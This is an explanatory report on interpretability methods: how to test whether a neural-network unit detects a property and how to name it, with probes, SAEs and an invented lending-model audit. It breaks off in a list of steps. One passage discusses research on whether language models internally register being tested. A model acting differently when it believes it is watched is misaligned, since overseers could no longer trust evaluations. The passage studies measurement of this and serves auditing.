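# Detecting a concept and naming it: how to establish what a neural network unit represents, and what an audit needs

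## What a unit is, and the two claims that can be made about it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Engineers choose the network's general structure, and training on examples then adjusts its weights, the multipliers inside it, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the rules for the intermediate numbers by hand, the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to provide one, often by picking out one of the intermediate numbers and asking what it represents.

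The computation runs in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a list of numbers for each token. Every layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token's numbers separately.

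### Four kinds of unit

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function of the network's input that yields a single number. Four kinds come up often.

A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. In the convolutional networks used on images, a channel is the grid of values that one small filter produces as it slides across the whole picture. Researchers usually reduce this grid to one number by taking its average or maximum. A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons. Its value is *v* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a list of weights. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

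The last kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, takes more explaining. An SAE is a second, smaller network that engineers train on the activations of the first. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, built at the AI company Anthropic, it rewrites the activations as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is a non-negative number giving how active a feature is on the current input. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the total size of the *f*s. The second penalty keeps nearly all the features at zero on any one input. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should respond to.

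Researchers look beyond individual neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that people regard as unrelated. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers), academic citations and English dialogue. Inception v1, an image network, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

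The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more properties than it has neurons. If each property is rare, the network can represent each one with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations will rarely interfere with each other. On this account, the interpretable units are directions, which outnumber the neurons, so an SAE is given many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

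Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the right token with certainty in a quarter of cases, but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the rest, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three more ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In one of them, the properties have perfectly separate directions, but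 those directions don't align with individual neurons.

The case against neurons has also weakened recently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few units are enough to preserve a behaviour, in this case making a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", not "the parents is"). In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, they ranked units by their contribution to the right verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, roughly as few as with SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used values from the output of the MLP block, where its neurons have been mixed together.

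SAEs also have drawbacks, since the reconstruction always leaves something out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. None of this settles which unit is best. Arora and colleagues measured how many units a behaviour needs, not whether anyone can say what each one responds to. All four kinds of unit remain in use, and the same two claims can be made about any of them.

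### The detection claim and the naming claim

The first claim is "this unit detects X". To test it, someone marks which inputs have the property X, without looking at the unit. Then one records the unit's activation on each input, picks a threshold above which the unit counts as active, and works out two fractions:

- precision = (active inputs that have the property) ÷ (all active inputs)
- recall = (active inputs that have the property) ÷ (all inputs that have the property)

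Oikarinen and colleagues have a small example. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. As a detector of pets it has precision 1 and recall 1. As a detector of dogs it has recall 1 but precision of only 2/3, because of the cat. As a detector of animals it has precision 1 and recall ½. (Their paper attaches the two words the other way round, because it treats the name as the thing doing the predicting. What it calls recall is the precision just defined.)

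This test doesn't require a word for the property. The marks could come from a measuring instrument, from records of what happened later, or from an expert who sorts cases by feel and can't say how. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as simply a set of inputs. But the marks must come from somewhere other than the unit, because every unit is trivially a perfect detector of "whatever activates this unit".

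The second claim is "this unit can be called X". The test is to give a person or a language model only the name, have them predict where the unit is active on new inputs, and compare the predictions with the real activations. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly describe a name as a human-readable approximation of the function that takes an input to the unit's activation. A name can therefore fail because the unit has no real pattern, or because the words don't convey the pattern it has.

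A unit can pass both tests, or one, or neither.

| Case | Unit | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Detects and rightly named | An "Arabic script" SAE feature in a small language model (Bricken and colleagues) | Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens but 81% of those that activate the feature, and 98% at high activation |
| Detects but unnamed | An SAE feature for tokens starting with "b" in the language model Gemma-2-2B (Zhang and colleagues) | It fires on at least 70% of such tokens, but also on "getBean" and "listBox", and no description captures the whole set |
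| Named but wrongly | Directions in the language model BERT (Sharkey and colleagues) | People gave the same direction very different meanings, depending on which texts the examples came from |
| Neither | The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean (Bricken and colleagues) | No single familiar property covers what activates it |

The Arabic case is among the clearest, but the match is still imperfect. Instead of a human reader, Bricken and colleagues used a formula that estimates how much more likely a piece of text is to occur in Arabic script than in ordinary training text. This was possible only because the script is a well-defined set of characters, and they say they picked features that were easy to check. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the formula's estimate. The feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the",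 but a different feature did.

Zhang and colleagues selected the "b" feature using the 70% criterion, so that figure is not a discovery. When they wrote a rule to describe the feature, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 over the model's whole vocabulary. They think the feature responds to something like "the letter near the start", which is a decent description but does not predict the unit's behavior.

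The BERT directions come from an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021). Annotators looked at the sentences that activated a direction most strongly and described what they had in common. When the sentences came from another dataset, the annotators gave a different description of the same direction. The descriptions can't all have been right, however well each one fitted the sentences it was based on.

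The "neither" in the last row is provisional. Zhang and colleagues point out that a neuron counts as polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary, because the inputs that activate it may have something in common that nobody has noticed yet.

### From a property to a unit, and from a unit to a description

Some researchers begin with a property and look for a unit that matches it, typically by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Others begin with a unit and try to describe it, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Sharkey and colleagues call the first approach concept-based interpretability and the second reverse engineering.

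Starting from a concept and starting from a unit often lead to different answers, even when both are done properly. Suppose a unit fires on every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car. Someone looking for a tiger unit will find this one, because it never misses a tiger, but someone who starts from the unit will report "tigers and cars".

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. On artificial data with overlapping clusters, they found the best combination of SAE features for each cluster, then checked which cluster best described that combination. They got a different cluster about 80% of the time when the original cluster's features also covered the whole of another cluster, but less than 5% of the time when the original cluster only lay inside another cluster's region. In Gemma-2-2B, only 0.3% of the human concepts they tried led to a feature and back to the same concept.

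A search that begins with a property can find only properties that somebody thought to look for. A description that begins with the unit depends on what the person reading the examples is inclined to see in them, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers in the field have too often treated such descriptions as conclusions rather than hypotheses. An auditor might start with a property and ask whether a lending model contains a detector for applicants' ethnicity, or start with a unit that drives refusals and ask what it is. Answering one of these questions doesn't automatically answer the other.

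### The frog's bug detector

The difficulty of naming what a unit represents is older than large artificial networks. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve. They placed the frog facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere and moved small objects across it with magnets.

Each fibre in one group fired when a small dark object, about three degrees across or less, moved into its patch of the visual field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. A straight edge had no effect. A dark square had no effect when it entered edge first, but produced a good response when it entered corner first. Making the light 300 times dimmer changed the response little. When the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It fired when they moved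 a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", Lettvin and his colleagues named each type of optic nerve fibre after the quality that excites it most, so they called one type "net convexity detectors". But they admitted they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach.

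If a name is meant to predict activity, "small dark moving thing" is a better name for the fibre than "bug". The fibre fires in response to a black disk on a magnet, whereas a reader who knew only the name "bug" would expect it to stay silent. The frog's behaviour also fits "small dark moving thing" better, since the frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect and will starve among food that keeps still.

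Many philosophers would object that what a signal is about need not be whatever sets it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the problem with the simplest theory, that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the "cat" state would mean "cat or crumpled paper", because the paper also caused it. The person would then have made no mistake, and no one ever could. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

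Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where the function comes from evolution or learning. This allows for error, since things don't always perform their functions. Dretske then found a case that was difficult for the proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters means down, towards the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby makes them swim up to their deaths. The magnets could be said to have misrepresented where the mud is, or to have correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured indicating the mud by favouring indicating the field, so the history fits both descriptions. Dretske's first answer was that only creatures able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing have states with a definite content. Barry Loewer objected that learning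 stops at death, which fixes the list of ways and leaves the content ambiguous again.

Ruth Millikan asked what had to be true for the systems that use the signal to do their job. For the frog, this suggests that the signal represents food, since snapping at specks helped its ancestors only when the specks were edible. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* continues the debate for a class of neurons that respond to small moving targets, which might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

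Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly every published test of a name can be reduced to a formula that computes a score from the unit's activations over a probe set (the inputs chosen for studying it) and a list of which of those inputs the name applies to. Two names that apply to exactly the same inputs in the probe set therefore get the same score on every such test. In a pond where the only small dark moving things are flies, nobody could choose between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" by recording from the fibre, however long they recorded. They would need an input that only one of the names applies to, such as a disk on a magnet. If two names apply to exactly the same inputs out of all possible ones, no firing data can distinguish them.

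The same problem can arise in an audit. Suppose a unit in a lending model fires on applicants from certain postcodes, and in the probe set those applicants are exactly the members of one ethnic group. "Postcode" and "ethnicity" then score the same, so an auditor who records one of them has no basis in the data for choosing it over the other.

This suggests an order of work for anyone checking a model. Detection comes first, because it needs only annotated inputs and there is little point in naming a unit that responds to nothing reliably. Then someone proposes a name and tests it on new inputs, including some for which rival names predict different responses. If the name fails, the next step is to find out whether it was poorly worded, the unit responds to a real pattern that no word fits, or there is no single pattern. Even a reliable detector with a good name may have no influence on the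 model's output, so the auditor also has to check whether the model uses it. It makes sense to compare the evidence with the rules for lending, medicine or any other regulated field only after these steps, and those rules may require more or less than a name.

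## Testing whether a unit detects a chosen property

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model contains a detector for applicants on parental leave. The application form doesn't ask about leave, but a recent fall in income together with a few other answers might indicate it. The auditor needs annotated applications and a unit's activation on each. The test is then mostly counting, and the hard part is choosing which applications to count over.

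Measures that need no annotations can't replace this test. Researchers often judge SAEs by such measures, for example by how few features are active at once. But Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that, for image models, these measures correlate neither with one another nor with a score for how interpretable the features are.

### The procedure

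The auditor starts by defining the property tightly enough that two annotators would usually agree on which applications have it. For example, the auditor must decide whether unpaid leave counts, and whether leave that ended last month does. Each decision changes how some applications are labeled, and so changes the score.

The probe set should include hard negatives, which are inputs that lack the property but resemble inputs that have it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the example of "is a politician" in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. If the probe set contains only people's names, some of them politicians, a unit that fires on anything political will pass, because the set has no other political content. If the set contains politicians and random words, a unit that fires on any person will pass. So the set needs both other people and other political content. For parental leave,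 the hard negatives would include applicants on sick leave, applicants between jobs, and parents who have gone back to work after having a baby.

The probe set also needs ordinary inputs in their natural proportions to measure how often the unit fires on everyday applications. Hard negatives only show what the unit confuses with the property.

Testing is more complicated on text because a property like "is in French" belongs to a whole passage, while a unit has a separate value on every token. Researchers often average the values over the passage, but then a unit that fires only on French nouns looks like a unit for French.

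The auditor now splits the probe set in two. They use one part to choose the activation threshold and, if there are many candidate units, the unit to test. They compute the scores on the other part, because if someone tries a hundred thresholds and reports the best result on the same data, that result is partly due to luck.

Finally, the auditor repeats the measurement on data from a different source, such as another year or another lender, to guard against a problem that Gurnee and colleagues ran into. They looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "prime factors" but not to either word in other contexts, and found many that did so almost perfectly on their first probe set. On a much wider collection of text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The first probe set had not revealed this because it contained little besides hard negatives.

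### Reading the scores when the property is rare

In an invented example, the auditor has 10,000 applications, 100 of them from people on parental leave. The unit fires on 90 of those 100 and on 198 of the other 9,900. Here are six common scores for this unit.

| Score | Calculation | Value | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | active with the property ÷ all with the property = 90 ÷ 100 | 0.90 | The unit rarely misses anyone on leave |
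| Accuracy | correct cases ÷ all cases = (90 + 9,702) ÷ 10,000 | 0.979 | The unit is almost never wrong |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of other applicants on whom the unit is silent = (0.90 + 0.98) ÷ 2 | 0.94 | The unit does well on both groups |
| Precision | active with the property ÷ all active = 90 ÷ 288 | 0.31 | Most people who activate the unit aren't on leave |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.46 | The unit is a mediocre match for the property |
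| Intersection over union (IoU) | active with the property ÷ (active, or with the property, or both) = 90 ÷ 298 | 0.30 | The unit and the property overlap rather little |

Accuracy is the most misleading of these. A unit that never fired would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 applicants, so its accuracy would be 0.99, higher than the real unit's. Balanced accuracy corrects for this (the same unit would score 0.5), but it ignores how rare the property is. Firing wrongly on 2% of the other 9,900 applicants produces 198 false positives, about twice the number of people on leave.

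Precision depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the auditor had used 100 applicants on leave and only 100 others, which is a common way to build a probe set. The same unit would fire on about 90 of the first group and 2 of the second, so its precision would be 0.98. Gurnee and colleagues describe a real case, in which a neuron detected research-paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw text. The neuron also fires on section titles, which are so rare in text that a random sample of negatives had hardly included them.

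Two more scores avoid choosing a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the property activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. A useless unit gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The counts above put the parental-leave unit's AUROC between 0.88 and 0.998, whatever the exact activations are, so AUROC, like balanced accuracy, would make the unit look very good to the auditor. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision over all levels of recall as the threshold comes down. A useless unit gets roughly the share of inputs that have the property, here 0.01, so the AUPRC reflects how rare the property is.

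Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores fall, as a usable score should, when the annotations are badly wrong. In one test they deleted half of a concept's annotations at random, and in another they added annotations where the concept was absent. Only F1, IoU, AUPRC, correlation and the related cosine similarity passed both tests. AUROC failed, as did precision and recall when used alone. If a unit fires on exactly the 100 applicants on leave, deleting 50 of the 100 annotations lowers its F1 from 1 to 0.67 but its AUROC only to 0.997.

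An auditor should consider precision and recall separately rather than rely on F1 alone, because low precision and low recall can have different causes. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the property or to several unrelated things. They found a neuron that fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles used as adjectives. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit responds to something narrower than the property, as with another of their neurons, which fired on most verbs but not passive ones.

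In the lending case, the low precision means that "parental leave" is probably the wrong description of the unit, but the unit could still harm people on leave. An applicant who activates it has a 31% chance of being on leave, compared with 1% for applicants in general, and if the model lowered the score of everyone who activated it, 90 of the 100 people on leave would be affected. The auditor should also report the counts, because with only 100 people on leave, the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 0.90 runs from about 0.83 to 0.94.

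### Probes

So far the auditor has had a unit in hand. An auditor who has only the property usually searches for one with a linear probe, which computes

probability of the property = σ(*v* · *h* + *b*)

where *v* · *h* is the value of a direction in the layer, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *v* and *b* until the probabilities match the annotations. The resulting direction is a unit like any other, so the same scores apply to it.

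A probe that uses every neuron in a layer can't show whether a single neuron would be enough to detect the property. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing, which allows at most *k* nonzero weights. They first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property, then searched these for the best *k*. With *k* = 1, the search finds the best single neuron. They tested over 100 properties on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One neuron they found fires on the word "return" only in programs written in the language Go, although many other programming languages use the word too. Another fires on French text and on French names in non-French text.

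If a probe does badly with one neuron but well with a handful, there are at least two possible explanations. The network may spread one property over several polysemantic neurons, or the property may be a combination of simpler ones, as "living female soccer player" would be for a model with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. The probe's score isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

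A high probe score can also come from the probe rather than the network. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 image concepts, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Each probe classified its own training images perfectly because a layer has far more activations than there were images. Training scores are therefore uninformative here, so researchers use held-out data, but even that may not be enough because a probe can sometimes apply memorised answers to the test set.

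Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much this matters. They trained probes to read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they invented a control task. Each word in the vocabulary received a random tag, and kept it wherever it appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Since most words in the test set also occur in the training set, memorising works well. They defined

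selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Judged on parts of speech alone, the two probes would look equally good. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank a model's layers differently. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

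That explanation means the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which is a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example with a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. It was the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had ranked it best. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain anything that helps with random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how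 briefly one can encode the annotations with the help of the activations, which takes account of the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy.

Researchers still use control tasks, now usually adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting the activations from one point in a model's step-by-step reasoning would let the model solve the task. Activations from earlier points work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The paper therefore shuffled the annotations among activations from the same position and trained control probes on these. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 comparisons, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. An auditor could do the same for parental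 leave by shuffling the annotations among applicants of the same age and income.

### A probe borrows its name from its annotations

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, because it may have picked up something correlated with the property that is also in the activations. Testing with random labels can reveal memorising but not this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. For example, people call a probe a "horse probe" because they trained it on pictures labelled as horses. If most of those pictures also show fields and fences, the probe may be detecting the fields and fences.

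Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from such correlates. They trained an ordinary probe to detect horses and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as having them. Then they trained a second probe to tell these 50 pictures from other pictures without horses, and tested how well it detected horses. They repeated this for all 148 concepts. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without examples of their concept averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

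The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44. This shows that 81% is weak evidence that a probe has found the intended property. It doesn't prove that the ordinary probes ignored their concepts, since the mistakes may have shared real parts or shapes with the concept. The paper recommends scoring probes on hard cases like these mistakes, and checking whether the response comes from the part of the picture where the object is.

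An even easier way to build a direction is to subtract the average activations on one set of examples from the average on another. Several groups have used this method to measure whether language models represent that they are being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and added each to the same tasks. Each of the 36 pairings gave a direction. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between the score along the direction and model size was +0.94 for one pairing, −0.02 for another and −0.82 for a third. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while directions built from different wording were much less similar (0.37).

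The two kinds of examples in the test data also differed largely by format. The examples of testing were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the examples of ordinary use were real user requests. Noël found that a direction containing no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. The scores therefore mostly measured the researchers' choice of examples, although the models may well register when someone is testing them, and Noël doesn't deny it. An auditor who describes "parental leave" to a model with a single set of invented applications takes the same risk, and should try several independently written sets.

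### Chance hits and dead salmon

Testing many units also produces false positives. An auditor might test each of an SAE's 16,384 features for an association with parental leave at the 5% level, where a feature with no connection to leave has a 5% chance of passing. If none of the features has any connection, about 819 (0.05 × 16,384) will still pass, and the auditor will surely find a few among them that look plausibly related to leave.

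The strictest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature passes only if its p-value is below about 0.000003. This makes even one false hit unlikely but may discard real detectors. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the features that pass.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) did this with a method called knockoffs. For every feature, the method generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the annotations. It then fits one classifier to the real and fake features together and compares the weight of each feature with the weight of its fake. A fake can outweigh its real feature only by chance, so the method uses the number of such cases to set how much larger a real feature's weight must be for the feature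 to pass. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active SAE features in one layer of a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews annotated as positive or negative. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, 129 features passed, and we would expect about 13 of them to be false.

A feature that carries information about sentiment can still miss the cutoff because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same signal. Enkhbayar nonetheless concludes that the remaining 75% carry none. The 10% guarantee also depends on a good model of how the features vary together, and the study used a bell-curve approximation, which fits poorly when values are often exactly zero. A feature can also pass and be useless as a detector. Given enough applications, one that fires on 3% of people on leave and 2% of everyone else will pass.

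A well-known warning about chance hits comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of spots they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since published work has found plausible-looking results in untrained networks with random weights, using probes, SAEs and several other methods. The paper's own demonstration ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. Some of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

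Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because random layers scramble their input without destroying the information in it. "Awful" and "superb" still lead to different activations, and a probe can learn the difference.

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. One runs the same method on *B* networks that have the same structure but random weights, and computes

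p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the 5% level. The paper's experiments covered three tasks, with 100 random networks each.

| Task | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers show an upward trend |
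| Parts of speech (BERT) | Every layer does much better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of place names (Pythia-160M) | Even the raw token embeddings, the model's input, explain about 45% of the variation | The final layers are clearly better |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the result in the first row, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one. More importantly, the comparison with random networks tests whether training made a property easier to detect, while precision and recall measure how well a unit detects it. A unit in a random network can be a good detector if the property is already easy to read from the input. If a probe finds parental leave in a lending model and does equally well on random copies of it, the auditor has learned that leave is easy to read from the application form,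 but not that training made the model pick it out. Both facts could matter, but the second would be a much more serious finding.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists other comparisons, such as shuffling the annotations or randomising only some of the layers, and recommends that researchers report which one they used. It considers chance a less serious problem than the possibility that several incompatible explanations may fit all the available data equally well, as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" did for the frog. No correction for chance can distinguish between such explanations.

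### When one unit is enough, and when it takes several

Sometimes a search for a single unit fails although the property is plainly there in the activations. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this must happen. They consider a group of one or more units, which counts as active only when all its members are, and distinguish three levels of success:

- *Detection*, in their sense, is coverage. The group is active on every input that has the property, ignoring exceptions of zero probability. This is a recall of 1 with no demand on precision, so a unit that always fires would qualify.
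- *Separation* also requires that at least one unit in the group is off for every input without the property. This means a precision and a recall of 1.
- *Approximation* extends the comparison to activations that no input in the data produces, and allows an error of up to some ε. A group can separate the known data perfectly and still be active across a large empty area, where a new kind of input might one day land.

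When separation is imperfect, they measure the error as the share of inputs the group gets wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. The parental-leave unit gets 10 + 198 = 208 of 10,000 applications wrong, an error of 0.021. F1 is 1 minus the number of mistakes divided by the combined size of the two sets, which gives 1 − 208 ÷ (100 + 288) = 0.46. When a property is rare, the error can therefore be tiny even if F1 is poor.

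Whether a ReLU unit can separate inputs with the property from inputs without it depends on where the inputs lie. The unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is above zero, so it is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. Below, P marks an input with the property and o marks an input without it.

```
  side by side        surrounded        surrounding

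   P P | o o            o o o             P P P
   P P | o o            o P o             P o P
   P P | o o            o o o             P P P
```

On the left, one line puts every P on one side and every o on the other, so one unit is enough. In general, the answer depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all of them. One ReLU unit can separate a property if and only if the hull of the inputs with the property and the hull of the inputs without it don't touch. When they don't touch, the boundary can go halfway between their two closest points. If the hulls share a point, that point is a weighted average of Ps and also of os, so a unit that is on for every P and off for every o would have to be both on and off there.

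In the middle picture, the rubber band around the os encloses the P, so no single unit can pick out the P alone, but several units together can. Suppose the P is at (0, 0) and the os are at the eight surrounding points, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). A unit that fires when *x* is below 0.5 is active on six of the nine points, so its precision is only 1/6. Adding a unit that fires when *x* is above −0.5 leaves three points on which both are active. A third unit, for *y* below 0.5, leaves two points, and a fourth, for *y* above −0.5, leaves only the P, although each of the four has a precision of only 1/6 by itself. The rule for groups is therefore weaker than the rule for single units. The hull of the inputs with the property must not contain or touch any input without it, but the hulls of the two sets of inputs may overlap.

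The picture on the right breaks even this rule. The o lies between Ps, and any ReLU unit that is on for two points is on for everything between them. No group of such units can exclude it, however large the group. (A network can still handle the case by combining units in another way, for example in a further layer.)

These theorems show whether suitable units could exist, not whether training produces them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained SAEs and measured the F1 of the best single feature and of the best group they found. They used artificial clusters, Imagenette's ten classes of photographs, and sentences from Yelp reviews labeled with the review's star rating. For the photographs and sentences, they trained the SAEs on activations from existing image and text models.

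| Property | F1 with one ReLU feature | F1 with a group |
|---|---|---|
| An artificial cluster surrounded by others | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven features) |
| Photographs of a tench, a kind of fish | 0.446 | 0.768 (five features) |
| Sentences from one-star reviews | 0.541 | 0.590 (three features) |

The artificial cluster behaves as the theorem predicts, but the tench result has a different cause. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate, and a single flat boundary in the image model's own activations separates it with almost no errors. The SAE had no feature with its boundary there. Part of the low score on the reviews must come from the annotations, because a neutral sentence in a one-star review counts as a one-star sentence.

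Adding a feature to a group can remove false hits, but it can also remove inputs that have the property. For 13 of the 15 real-world properties, the best result with ReLU features came from a group. Zhang and colleagues also trained Top-K SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest feature values on each input and set the rest to zero. When they compared both types, a single Top-K feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15. A Top-K feature is set to zero when *k* others have higher values, so its active region can have a more complicated shape than one side of a flat boundary. A single unit's high score may therefore depend partly on the values of other features.

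Finally, the team trained SAEs on Imagenette without the tench images, then looked for features that detect tench. The best group of Top-K features reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when the training data had included tench. With ReLU features, the F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). So an SAE can detect some cases of a property it has no feature for, but it misses many. An auditor who finds no single SAE feature for parental leave should train a probe on the full layer before reporting that the model has no detector for it.

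## Giving a unit a name

In the invented lending model, only 90 of the 288 applicants who activate the unit are on parental leave, so the auditor needs candidates for a better name than "parental leave". The methods for producing candidates differ mainly in the form a name can take: an item from a list, a logical formula, a sentence or a set of weights. Each form excludes some names, regardless of what the unit represents.

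### Picking from a list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues set the pattern for images in *Network Dissection* (2017). Their method needs pictures in which someone has marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. Their collection, Broden, covers about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. To name a channel, the method

1. runs every picture through the network and records the channel's grid of values,
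2. sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of those values exceed,
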